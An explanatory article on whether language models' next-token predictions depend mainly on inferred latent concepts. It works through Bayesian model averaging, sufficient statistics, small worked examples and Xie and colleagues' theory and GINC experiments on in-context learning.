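# When language model predictions depend mainly on latent concepts rather than the full prompt

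## Next-token prediction, latent variables and in-context learning

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs again. The tokens it starts with are the prompt, and the tokens it adds are the continuation.

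The next-token distribution could in principle depend on every detail of the prompt. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have argued that it depends mostly on general properties of the text, such as its topic or the task it sets. Prompts often leave these properties unstated, so the model has to infer them, and the literature calls them latent concepts. If the argument is right, a thousand-token prompt affects the prediction mainly by indicating a concept, and much else in the prompt could change without much effect on what comes next. Statisticians can prove this for some very simple random processes, but it is harder to establish for text, which is more complex.

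### The chain rule

The probability of any sequence of tokens splits into a product of next-token probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". This formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence because it assumes nothing about where the sequence came from. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Training a language model consists largely of adjusting its weights to make that sum as high as possible on a huge body of text.

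Each factor in the product conditions on all the tokens before it. Early language models conditioned only on the last few words. A transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models, uses an attention mechanism that can draw on every earlier token in the context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens, and the chain rule allows each of them its own next-token distribution. Training text can cover only a tiny fraction of these prompts, so a model that predicts well on new ones must rely on something they share with the text it was trained on. In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ask whether this shared element resembles the hidden variable in a topic model.

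### Topic models

A latent variable is a quantity that helped to produce the data but does not appear in it. The simplest topic model has just one per document. First draw a concept, written θ, from a list of possible concepts. Then draw every token from the distribution belonging to that concept. A reader sees the tokens and never sees θ, so the probability of the document is a sum over all the concepts that might have produced it:

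P(w₁, …, wₙ) = Σ P(θ) × P(w₁, …, wₙ | θ)

The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), is slightly more complex. Each topic is a distribution over the vocabulary, so a geology topic would give high probability to "mineral" and "sedimentary". Each document has its own mixture of topics. To generate each word, the model draws a topic from that mixture and then a word from that topic. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) fitted an LDA model with 20 topics to Wikipedia articles. One topic had "storm", "hurricane", "winds" and "damage" among its leading words. The fitting procedure used only the words in the articles, and the researchers added the label "Weather" afterwards.

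A concept can affect the order of words as well as their frequency. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) first draw a concept and then generate the document from a hidden Markov model, which moves through a series of unseen states and emits a token at each one. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. Their example is the Wikipedia biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Word order in such a text carries information even when the concept is known, whereas in LDA it carries none.

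### From tokens back to the concept

Generating text runs from the concept to the tokens. Prediction has to go the other way first, and Bayes' rule does this:

P(θ | prompt) = P(prompt | θ) × P(θ) / P(prompt)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of the concept before any tokens arrive. P(prompt | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that this concept would produce this prompt. The left side is the posterior over concepts, and the denominator only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

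To predict the next token, take the prediction that each concept would make, weight it by that concept's posterior probability, and add up:

P(next | prompt) = Σ P(next | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt)

This weighted average is the posterior predictive distribution. In a topic model with one concept per document, the first factor is P(next | θ), because each token is drawn independently given the concept.

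The left-hand side is the factor in the chain rule that a good predictor has to output, and the weighted average is one way to compute it when the text came from a process with a latent concept. Training does not require a model to hold an explicit list of concepts or calculate the sum. The model only has to get the probabilities right, and for such text any network that does so behaves as if it had calculated the sum.

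### In-context learning

The idea attracted attention because it offers an explanation of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, when they presented the model GPT-3. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports Brown and colleagues' definition, in which the model receives an instruction, a few demonstrations of a task, or both, and then completes further instances "simply by predicting what comes next".

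Wang and colleagues give an example prompt that opens with two demonstrations, each a film review followed by a label: "Great movie. Positive." and "The worst movie ever. Negative." The prompt then gives an unlabeled test input, "Can't wait to see the second movie!", and the desired continuation is "Positive". The prompt contains no instruction to classify the reviews. If the demonstrations had paired each review with a French translation, the desired continuation would have been a French translation of the test input.

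In the Bayesian account, the demonstrations affect the prediction by shifting the posterior towards the concept "film reviews with sentiment labels". Xie and colleagues gave GPT-3 "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", and it ranked "Polish" first. The first two lines show that a nationality should come next, but they are no evidence about Curie's, which has to come from the model's weights.

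### An example with two concepts

A language with two tokens, "a" and "b", and two concepts can illustrate all of this and is small enough to work by hand. Concept A emits "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1, and concept B does the reverse. Each token is drawn independently from the active concept, and the two concepts have equal prior probability.

Suppose the prompt is "aab". Concept A would produce it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and concept B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The prior is even, so the odds are 81 to 9, or 9 to 1, in favour of A, and the posterior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The probability that the next token is "a" is then

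0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The same calculation for some other prompts gives:

| Prompt | Odds, A to B | Probability that "a" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| a | 9 to 1 | 0.82 |
| aa | 81 to 1 | 0.89 |
| aab | 9 to 1 | 0.82 |
| aabb | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

Each "a" multiplies the odds by 9 and each "b" divides them by 9. If d is the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s, the odds are 9^d to 1, and the prediction is (0.9 × 9^d + 0.1) / (9^d + 1). The prediction therefore depends on the prompt only through d. The order of the letters doesn't matter, so "aab", "aba" and "baa" all give 0.82, and "a" alone gives 0.82 too, because prompts of different lengths can have the same d. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) uses the statistical term "predictive sufficient statistic" for a summary that predicts as well as the whole sequence, and here the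 whole number d is one.

The same arithmetic appears in an old problem from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and a second holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by flipping a fair coin, draws 12 chips with replacement, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Bogomolny's *Bayesian Odds* calculates the odds for the mostly red bag as (7/3)^4, or about 29.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.967. The exponent is the number of red draws minus the number of blue, so 104 red and 100 blue would give the same odds. Draws that are equally likely under both hypotheses don't change the odds. In the economics experiment *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a quarter of the signals were deliberately uninformative in this way. A Bayesian's log-odds would not change after one of these signals and would move by 0.4055 after any other.

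Token order doesn't affect the prediction in this example because the tokens are independent draws once the concept is fixed. Such a sequence is exchangeable, meaning that its probability stays the same when its items are reordered. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse, that an exchangeable process that can go on indefinitely always behaves like independent draws given some latent variable. Length doesn't matter once the difference between the counts of "a" and "b" is known, but only because there are just two concepts and they mirror each other. A prompt with 51 "a"s and 50 "b"s looks like the record of a fair coin, yet the two-concept reasoner still gives "a" a probability of 0.82 because a fair coin is not among its hypotheses. If the probability of "a" could instead be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand, the prediction after k "a"s in n tokens would be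 (k + 1) / (n + 2). That prompt would then give 0.505, while "a" and "aab", which previously gave the same prediction, would give 0.67 and 0.60. Order still wouldn't matter, but the prediction would depend on two numbers instead of one, so how much a prompt can be condensed without changing the prediction depends on which concepts are possible.

### Real models and real prompts

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this setting on real language models, with "heads" and "tails" as tokens. They gave open models prompts listing the results of earlier flips and measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next flip. Every model started out biased towards heads. The models without instruction tuning put roughly 60 to 80 per cent on heads even when the prompt explicitly stated a different bias. Showing the models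 actual flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips already improved the predictions a lot, though a hundred did not remove the error entirely. The researchers conclude that the updating is broadly Bayesian and that most of the error comes from bad priors.

The models departed from ordinary Bayesian updating, though, because the order of the flips affected their predictions. Gupta and colleagues gave them sequences of 100 flips and fitted a discount factor to each model, which multiplies the weight of all earlier flips each time a new one arrives. A factor of 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. The eight fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. They call the discount slight, which fits 0.91 much better than 0.31. At 0.31, all the earlier flips together count for less than half as much as the latest one. With the 0.47 fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two-concept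 example would give another "a" a probability of 0.85 after "baa" but only 0.37 after "aab".

One should not read too much into the exact values, because the coin's bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through these sequences, and a correct Bayesian reasoner who suspected a change would also give older flips less weight. But that reasoner could not ignore the order of the flips either.

In a newer test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open-weight models 100 flips of a fixed coin, one per conversational turn, and compared their predictions with the (k + 1) / (n + 2) rule. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to one half, while larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1 when the rule gave a moderate value. Putting the same flips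 in a single prompt could also visibly change the small models' predictions, so the layout of the evidence had an effect beyond the counts. This effect was smaller in the larger models, and all seven are modest by the standards of 2026.

Words in a text, unlike coin flips, are not independent draws. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language is not exchangeable and base their argument on the narrower claim that the topic of a text depends little on the order of its words. A prompt full of demonstrations is also very improbable under the distribution the model learned from. As Xie and colleagues point out, a biography hardly ever goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The model has to recover the concept despite this mismatch. In their survey of the theoretical work, Zhou and colleagues note that its conclusions come from simplified architectures and controlled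 synthetic experiments, and they leave open whether any of these conclusions apply to standard models in ordinary use.

The question is whether a real prompt has a counterpart to the number d, a summary much smaller than the prompt from which one could recover the model's next-token distribution, at least approximately. For the sentiment prompt, "label this review" plausibly covers most of what the two demonstrations contribute. But if a prompt gives someone's phone number and later asks for it back, a summary that only identifies the task as repeating a phone number omits the digits needed to predict the answer.

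## What it means for a concept to stand in for the prompt

The claim that a prompt acts through its concept can be weak or strong, depending on how much of the prompt remains in the prediction formula once the concept is included. The weakest version keeps the whole prompt and holds for any latent variable. The strongest version removes the whole prompt and fails for many ordinary prompts unless the concept is very detailed. An intermediate version removes only the demonstrations.

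### The averaging formula

The posterior predictive distribution was

P(next | prompt) = Σ P(next | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt)

Xie and colleagues start from this formula, with an integral instead of the sum. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) presents the formula, usually called Bayesian model averaging, as the general recipe for Bayesian prediction.

Each term in the sum equals P(next, θ | prompt), the joint probability of the next token and the concept given the prompt, so adding the terms over every θ gives P(next | prompt). This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any θ that has a joint distribution with the text. For example, θ could be the day of the week on which the author wrote the document. Weighting the prediction for each day by the probability of that day given the prompt, then adding the results, gives exactly the original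 next-token distribution.

So the averaging formula is not evidence that a model infers tasks or topics. The substance of Xie and colleagues' theory is in the assumptions they add to the formula, mainly that documents come from hidden Markov models and that the concepts differ so much that examples are enough to distinguish them.

The prompt appears twice on the right-hand side, in the posterior and in the prediction given each concept. Saying that the concept stands in for the prompt means removing all or part of the prompt from the prediction given each concept.

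### Removing the demonstrations

Suppose the prompt consists of demonstrations followed by a test input x, and let y be the answer. Wang and colleagues base their analysis of in-context learning on

P(y | demonstrations, x) = Σ P(y | θ, x) × P(θ | demonstrations, x)

Here the demonstrations affect only the weights. If two sets of demonstrations lead to the same posterior for a given test input, they lead to the same prediction, even if their wording is very different.

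Wang and colleagues derive this from an assumption about how the data are generated. The test input x, the concept θ and random noise together determine the answer, and whoever builds the prompt picks the test example independently of the demonstrations. Given θ and x, only the noise is unknown, and the demonstrations carry no information about it.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. If one demonstration is the test review itself, labeled "Negative", most people would just copy that label. Under the formula, the label can make some concepts more probable than others, but it doesn't affect the answer once the concept is fixed.

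In Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov model, the demonstrations also retain some influence when the concept is known. The separator between examples, such as a line break, narrows down the hidden state at the start of the test input without identifying it, so the probabilities for that state still depend a little on the earlier examples. Xie and colleagues assume that this influence is too small to change which answer ranks first. Their result therefore concerns the top answer, whereas the formula above requires every probability to match.

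*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) makes the same kind of claim about the internals of real models. It reports that in-context learning often behaves like a transformer with only two inputs, the test query and a single vector computed from the demonstrations.

### Removing the whole prompt

Wang and colleagues' introduction contains a stronger formula, which removes the test input as well:

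P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | θ) × P(θ | prompt)

They offer it as a simplifying assumption, modelled on topic models, and propose to investigate whether it suits language models. Their theorem uses the weaker formula that keeps the test input, so support for the theorem doesn't necessarily support this stronger assumption.

Under this formula, the tokens within the continuation may still depend on one another. But the boundary between prompt and continuation can fall anywhere in a text. If the formula held at every boundary with the same θ, each token would be independent of all earlier tokens given θ, as in the language of "a"s and "b"s. English isn't like that for any ordinary topic, because "New" makes "York" more likely whether the subject is finance or baseball. So either the formula applies only at certain places, such as the end of a prompt, or the latent variable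 has to change as the text goes on.

Zhang and colleagues analyse both fixed and changing latent variables. When the tokens are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the latent variable θ is fixed, and once it is known, the prompt adds no information about the next token. In a hidden Markov model, the variable that makes the prompt redundant is the hidden state that generates the next token. This state can differ at every position, so it is much more local than a task or topic.

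### The concept and the posterior

A statistic is a quantity that one can compute from the data. Zhang and colleagues accordingly define a predictive sufficient statistic as a function s of the token sequence for which

P(next | prompt) = P(next | s(prompt))

A latent concept can't meet this definition, because it isn't a function of the prompt. In the two-letter language, concepts A and B can both produce "aab", so we can't tell from "aab" which one did. But the prompt does determine the posterior, which is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

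The posterior and the concept also give different predictions. After "aab", the posterior gives another "a" a probability of 0.82, but the probability is 0.9 if the concept is known to be A and 0.1 if it is known to be B. The concept contains information that the prompt doesn't, so it can't be a summary of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues write that the concept variable "acts like an approximate sufficient statistic". The approximation is good when the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one concept. Suppose two concepts start out equally likely, and one produces "a" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After six "a"s in a row, the odds favor the first concept by 531,441 to 1, and the predicted probability of another "a" is within two millionths of 0.9. When the prompt is short or ambiguous, treating the most likely concept as certain makes the prediction too confident.

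The posterior over concepts can replace the prompt only if the prompt has no further effect on the prediction once the concept is known. If this holds for the demonstrations but not the test input, a sufficient summary of the prompt must include both the posterior and the test input. In Xie and colleagues' model, the summary must include the joint probabilities of the concept and the current hidden state.

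A posterior can also be large. With two concepts it is one number, but with a million it can take 999,999 numbers, far more than most prompts have tokens. In simple cases, a few counts can be enough to determine it. For a coin of unknown bias, the posterior is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and the counts of heads and tails determine that curve, but nobody has a comparable pair of counts for English prose.

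Work on what models learn also tends to involve posteriors over concepts, even when it is phrased in terms of the concepts themselves. *I Predict Therefore I Am* proposes a process that generates text from discrete latent concepts and proves, under what its abstract calls mild conditions, that the representations a model learns from next-token prediction approximate the log posterior probabilities of those concepts. Hendel and colleagues compute their task vector θ(S) from the set of demonstrations S, so it is a candidate for a sufficient statistic in the strict sense, although the notation makes it look like a concept.

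### Three prompts

The formulas give different verdicts on ordinary prompts. Take these three:

- The sentiment prompt, with two labelled film reviews and then "Can't wait to see the second movie!"
- A set of staff notes that begins "The passcode for the north door is 482913", continues with a page about deliveries, and ends "The passcode for the north door is"
- A news story that breaks off at "The announcement names neither the buyer"

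The last two prompts have no demonstrations, but the same question applies if we treat the final unfinished sentence as the test input and everything before it as the demonstrations. The averaging formula necessarily holds for all three prompts.

| Prompt | Concept | Given the concept and the final part, does the earlier text matter? | Given the concept alone, does the prompt matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
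| Sentiment | Label film reviews | Very little | Yes |
| Passcode | Staff notes that repeat their facts | Yes | Yes |
| Unfinished sentence | Business news | Very little | Yes |

Someone who knows the task can label the last review without seeing the other two, provided that the concept includes the answer format, as Wang and colleagues' concept does. Without the format, they might answer "positive" instead of "Positive", or "five stars". They still need the last review, which is the test input, because without it they could do no better than predict each label at its usual frequency.

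The passcode prompt is a counterexample to both of the stronger formulas. There are a million six-digit codes, and each gives a prompt with the same topic, task, format and final sentence. If all codes are equally likely, a predictor given only the concept and the final sentence assigns the right one a probability of one in a million. Its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually came next, is about 20 bits over the six digits, compared with almost zero for a predictor given the whole prompt.

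In the news story, the next word is almost certainly "nor" because "neither" appears a few words earlier. The topic and the earlier paragraphs hardly matter. Adding "a 'nor' is due" to the concept could save the stronger formula, and a state in a hidden Markov model could record that kind of information. But the addition would apply only until the "nor" appears.

### When the concept is the prompt

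Every failure in the table can be easily repaired by adding the missing detail to the concept, whether that is the sentiment of the last review, the passcode or the pending "nor". If nothing limits what a concept can contain, the concept can be the prompt itself. The posterior then gives that concept a probability of 1, the prompt adds nothing to the concept, and the strongest formula is true.

Concept sufficiency in this sense is also uninformative, because the same argument applies to a lookup table with a separate, unrelated entry for every possible prompt. If concept sufficiency is true of that table, it can't explain how language models work.

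Wang and colleagues' definitions don't by themselves prevent θ from encoding the whole prompt. Their θ is continuous and may have many dimensions, and even a single real number can encode a whole book in its decimal places. A separate assumption limits θ by giving each task one value that all its examples share. But they take the list of tasks as given, so if "give the code 482913" counts as a task, it gets its own concept.

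One reply is to limit the size of the concept in advance. With 10 bits there are only 1,024 possible concepts, too few for a million passcodes. Clever encoding doesn't get around the limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. As Chedid notes, "01" repeated many times has a short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself. A list of randomly chosen passcodes will almost always be one of these incompressible strings. The size limit therefore improves the claim by making it falsifiable, and the claim is false for long enough random codes.

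But a size limit still allows concepts that merely rename the model's output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the concept "the next word is 'nor'" takes less than 16 bits to specify and gives a perfect prediction. More generally, the next-token distribution is itself a predictive sufficient statistic under Zhang and colleagues' definition, since one can compute it from the prompt and it gives the right prediction.

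The other common reply is that many prompts must share a concept. This excludes a concept that copies one prompt, but not "the next word is 'nor'", which very many prompts share, or "the code is 482913", which fits any document that contains that code.

Sharing is a better test if it requires one concept to work with many different test inputs. Wang and colleagues' setup requires this, because the concept for a task must give the right answer for every x in the task. "Label film reviews" passes, since the same concept still yields the label for a different review. "The next word is 'nor'" fails when the sentence changes. "The code is 482913" works only for a few rewordings of one question, and a set with a concept for every possible code would exceed the size limit.

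Limiting a concept's size and requiring it to be reused across test inputs give the claim some content. Under these conditions, the claim is roughly true for the sentiment prompt and false for the passcode. But someone still has to decide how many bits a concept may have and how many inputs it must serve, and allowing more bits will nearly always reduce the prediction error. Sufficiency is therefore a matter of degree, and a theory without a stated limit is hard to test.

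A trained network's internal vectors may also be large enough to hold the whole prompt, so a vector that appears to encode a concept may simply store the input. Zhang and colleagues tested this in small transformers trained on sequences of random numbers. The vectors had 128 dimensions and the sequences in question had ten tokens, so memorising them would have been easy. A simple decoder could read the sufficient statistics from the vector at the tenth token, and it recovered that token perfectly. Its guesses for the other nine were noisy, though they correlated with the true values, as expected when all ten come from the same distribution. This suggests that the vector mostly summarised the sequence instead of storing it. However, a simple decoder can miss information that a network stores in a complicated way, and sequences of random numbers contain no details, such as a passcode, that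 the network will need later.

### Facts and intentions outside the text

In the cases so far, a long enough prompt could in principle reveal the concept. But much of what determines the next word never appears in the text. Someone who writes "The meeting is on" usually knows the day, but a reader may have no way to work it out.

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, writes z for these circumstances, which include facts about the world as well as the writer's beliefs and goals. The full conditional, P(next | text, z), depends on both the text and the circumstances. Averaging it over the circumstances that the text leaves open gives the text-only conditional:

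P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, z) × P(z | text)

This is the averaging formula again, with z in place of θ. Corielli distinguishes a trained model's next-token distribution from both conditionals because the model learns from a finite amount of text. Ideally, the model's distribution matches the text-only conditional, but it can't match the full conditional because z is not among the model's inputs.

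*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of communication, where the speaker's intended meaning is a random variable separate from the utterance and the context. The meaning might be one of a short list of pronouns or a point in a space of colours.

Corielli calls a text sufficient when the circumstances z add nothing to it, so that P(next | text, z) equals P(next | text). Concept sufficiency is the reverse condition, in which the text adds nothing once the concept is known. A prompt can satisfy either condition without the other. The passcode prompt contains the digits, so further facts about the building add almost nothing, but no small concept can replace the prompt. With "aab" in the two-letter language, the concept can replace the prompt, but the prompt isn't sufficient by itself, because learning that the concept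 is A would still move the prediction from 0.82 to 0.9.

Corielli's main example has two regimes, one in which the symbols 0 and 1 strictly alternate and one in which each symbol is a fair coin flip. A run of coin flips sometimes alternates by chance, and is then indistinguishable from the alternating regime by text alone. If the posterior probability of the alternating regime is 0.8, an ideal text-only predictor gives the alternating symbol a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the coin regime is active, the correct probability is 0.5. The predictor's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is then 0.47 bits, while the full conditional has 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap and the resulting overconfidence "false authority".

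"False authority" is a harsh name for it, because the predictor is perfectly calibrated. The symbol alternates next in 90 per cent of all the texts that look like this one. The predictor is too confident in the coin cases and not confident enough in the alternating ones, as any predictor missing relevant information will be. The example shows that a better model of the text would not help, but knowing which regime is active would still reduce the uncertainty by 0.27 bits, averaged over both regimes.

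Changing the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more or less random, doesn't supply the missing information either. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the alternating symbol falls from 0.9 to 0.75. That is closer to the correct probability if the coin is active, but in the alternating regime the predictor would pick an impossible symbol 25% of the time instead of 10%.

Outside evidence, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output, can help. Corielli represents it as a signal that identifies the correct regime with a fixed probability. When the coin is active and the signal correctly identifies it, the coin becomes the likelier regime only if the signal's reliability exceeds 0.8, the probability of the alternating regime based on the text alone. At a reliability of 0.9, the probability of the alternating regime drops to 0.31 and that of the alternating symbol to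 0.65. Only a signal that is never wrong lowers the symbol's probability to one half. The model must also have learned to treat the signal as evidence. A calendar entry in the prompt, for example, won't help a model predict the day of a meeting if it has never learned to use one.

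## How examples in a prompt single out one concept

For a prompt to act mainly through one concept, its demonstrations have to shift almost all of the posterior onto that concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, for a particular kind of training text, this happens as the number of demonstrations grows. They couldn't rely on the standard result on posterior concentration, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, because it typically assumes independent observations that come from the same distribution as the model, and prompts violate both conditions.

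### Documents and prompts

The training documents come from the hidden Markov models described earlier, in which the concept θ sets the probabilities of moving between hidden states. The next state depends only on the current one, and each token depends only on the state at its own position. Because each document follows one concept throughout, a model can predict the later tokens better by inferring the concept from the early ones.

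A prompt in this theory contains n examples, all from the same concept θ*. Each example begins at a newly drawn starting state and follows θ* for k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last one is the answer. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples. The prompt ends with a test input of k − 1 tokens, and the model has to predict its answer.

The jumps between examples can make the prompt very improbable even under θ*. Bayesian updating can still favor θ*, because it only compares how probable the prompt is under different concepts.

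Xie and colleagues also assume that the trained model reproduces the training distribution exactly, so their proof is only about probabilities and doesn't depend on how neural networks work.

### Why the wrong concepts lose their weight

By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of a concept is proportional to P(θ) × P(prompt | θ). Dividing every weight by the same number, P(prompt | θ*), leaves their proportions unchanged:

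weight of θ ∝ P(θ) × P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. Xie and colleagues write it as exp(n × r_n(θ)), where

r_n(θ) = (1/n) × log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

So r_n is the log-likelihood ratio per example. For θ*, it is 0, so the factor exp(n × r_n) is always 1. If r_n settles at a negative number for every other concept, their factors shrink towards zero and only θ* keeps its weight. At r_n = −0.5, for example, the factor is 0.0067 after 10 examples and 0.000045 after 20. A prior that favours a wrong concept only delays this. At the same r_n, a concept that starts out a thousand times more probable than θ* would lose its lead after 14 examples.

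If the examples were independent given the concept, r_n would be the average of n similar terms, and by the law of large numbers it would approach minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true concept to the other. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of log(P/Q) over data drawn from P, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. In the language of "a"s and "b"s, the divergence from concept A to concept B is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). When A is the true concept, each token therefore divides the odds for B by a geometric average of about 5.8.

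In a hidden Markov model, the end of one example can affect the start of the next. Earlier tokens can affect the next example only through the hidden state, and the delimiter limits this effect by narrowing down what that state could be. Treating the examples as independent then introduces an error in the log-likelihood of at most a constant per example. This error accumulates with each example, so it doesn't fade as the prompt gets longer, and each example has to supply enough evidence to outweigh it.

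### The distinguishability condition

Xie and colleagues turn this comparison into a condition that every wrong concept θ has to satisfy:

KL₁(θ*‖θ) + … + KL_k(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KL_j is the average divergence at the j-th token of an example, given the tokens before it in that example, so the left side is the evidence that one example provides against θ. The right side has two error terms, one for the unusual starting points of examples and one for the delimiters.

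The start term is log(1/c), where c is the smallest probability of any hidden state starting a document under θ*. The delimiter term depends on how much the probability of a delimiter, such as a line break, varies between concepts and between hidden states. It is zero if that probability is the same for all of them.

With 100 hidden states, c can't exceed 0.01, so the start term alone is at least 4.6 nats. Even with an ideal delimiter, each example would have to favour θ* over every rival by an average factor of more than 100, whereas for independent data from a matching distribution, any average factor above 1 is enough in the long run. But the condition is only sufficient and relies on worst-case bounds, so a prompt that fails it may still identify the right concept.

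Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add terms to the left side while the right side stays the same. Any token in an example can provide this extra evidence, including tokens in the input.

The theorem also needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Certain hidden states always emit the delimiter, and no others ever do | Limits how much one example can affect the next |
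| The probability of a delimiter stays within fixed bounds under every concept | Stops line breaks from counting as strong evidence for a wrong concept |
| Examples start in roughly the same hidden states as training text does after a delimiter | Keeps the top answer the same despite uncertainty about the hidden state |
| θ* is one of the training concepts | Gives the posterior a correct concept to settle on |
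| Under θ*, every hidden state can follow every other and every token can occur; the prior covers all concepts | Ensures that no prompt rules out θ* completely |

Given all this, the model's top answer approaches the best possible answer as n goes to infinity, and its error rate approaches the minimum.

If some rival concept fails the condition, its KL divergence from θ* must be small, so its predictions can't differ much from those of θ*. Xie and colleagues use this to bound the extra errors in two further cases, one where predictions vary smoothly with the concept and one where test inputs vary in length. They say the bound falls roughly as 1/k, where k is the length of each example, because they treat the function that converts KL divergence into an error rate as roughly linear. But that function behaves like a square root near zero, so for long examples the bound falls as 1/√k, and quadrupling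 their length only halves it.

### The local hidden state

Once θ* has all the weight, the prediction is

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(y | x, h, θ*) × P(h | examples, x, θ*)

Here h is the hidden state in which the test input x starts. The examples still have a slight influence through h, even once the concept is fixed. Suppose the concept is an encyclopedia article and the test input begins with "Jordan". Even if we know the concept, "Jordan" could be a person or a country.

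The third assumption in the table is supposed to keep this uncertainty from changing which answer ranks first. Let Δ be the difference in probability between the best answer and the second best. Xie and colleagues require that the starting distribution in prompts and the one after a delimiter differ by less than Δ/4 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. They argue that the probability of an answer then changes by less than Δ/2, too little to change the ranking.

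This argument has a gap when the test input is rare. Suppose only two starting states can produce the test input, and one leads to the answer "red" and the other to "blue". Examples start in these states with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02, so the best answer is "blue", with probability 2/3. After a delimiter in training text, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, so the model answers "red". The two starting distributions differ by only 0.01, well below the limit of Δ/4 = 0.083, but the top answer changes. The gap arises because the proof compares probabilities before dividing them by the probability of the test input, which is 0.03. Requiring the starting probabilities to have similar ratios, instead of small differences, would close the gap.

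### The GINC experiments

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning). Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for every pair. For example, if the entity is Einstein and the property is nationality, the token would be "German". At each step, the entity stays the same with probability at least 0.9, while the property changes according to the concept. The researchers generated 1,000 training documents, about 10 million tokens in total, from five equally likely concepts.

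The prompts contained between 0 and 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. The researchers counted the most probable token as the correct answer, so chance played no part in the scoring. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of 10 tokens, the average accuracies over five training runs, in per cent, were:

| Model | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
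|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. It did best with every vocabulary, so the prompts evidently contained enough information to answer nearly all the questions. The small transformers' low scores must therefore have a cause other than a lack of information in the prompts.

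With the 50-token vocabulary, the LSTM answered far more prompts correctly than the 12-layer transformer, although its loss on ordinary documents was slightly worse (1.35 versus 1.33). So two models can predict ordinary text about equally well but differ a lot on prompts, which are rare in that text. The theorem doesn't explain this difference because it applies only to models that fit the training distribution perfectly.

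A larger vocabulary generally raised accuracy even though there were more possible answers. Xie and colleagues explain that with more tokens, fewer hidden states share the same token, so the current state is easier to infer. This fits the formula above, in which the prediction depends on both the hidden state and the concept.

The researchers also changed the training data. When all the documents came from a single concept, adding examples to the prompt made no difference. When the transitions were random, the training data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, but the model still couldn't learn from examples in the prompt. The researchers conclude that a mixture of concepts is important and that variety alone isn't enough. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training.

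Some results do not fit the simple picture of evidence adding up with each example. Reordering the same four examples changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. In a version with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, but recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar prompt structure caused the initial drop.

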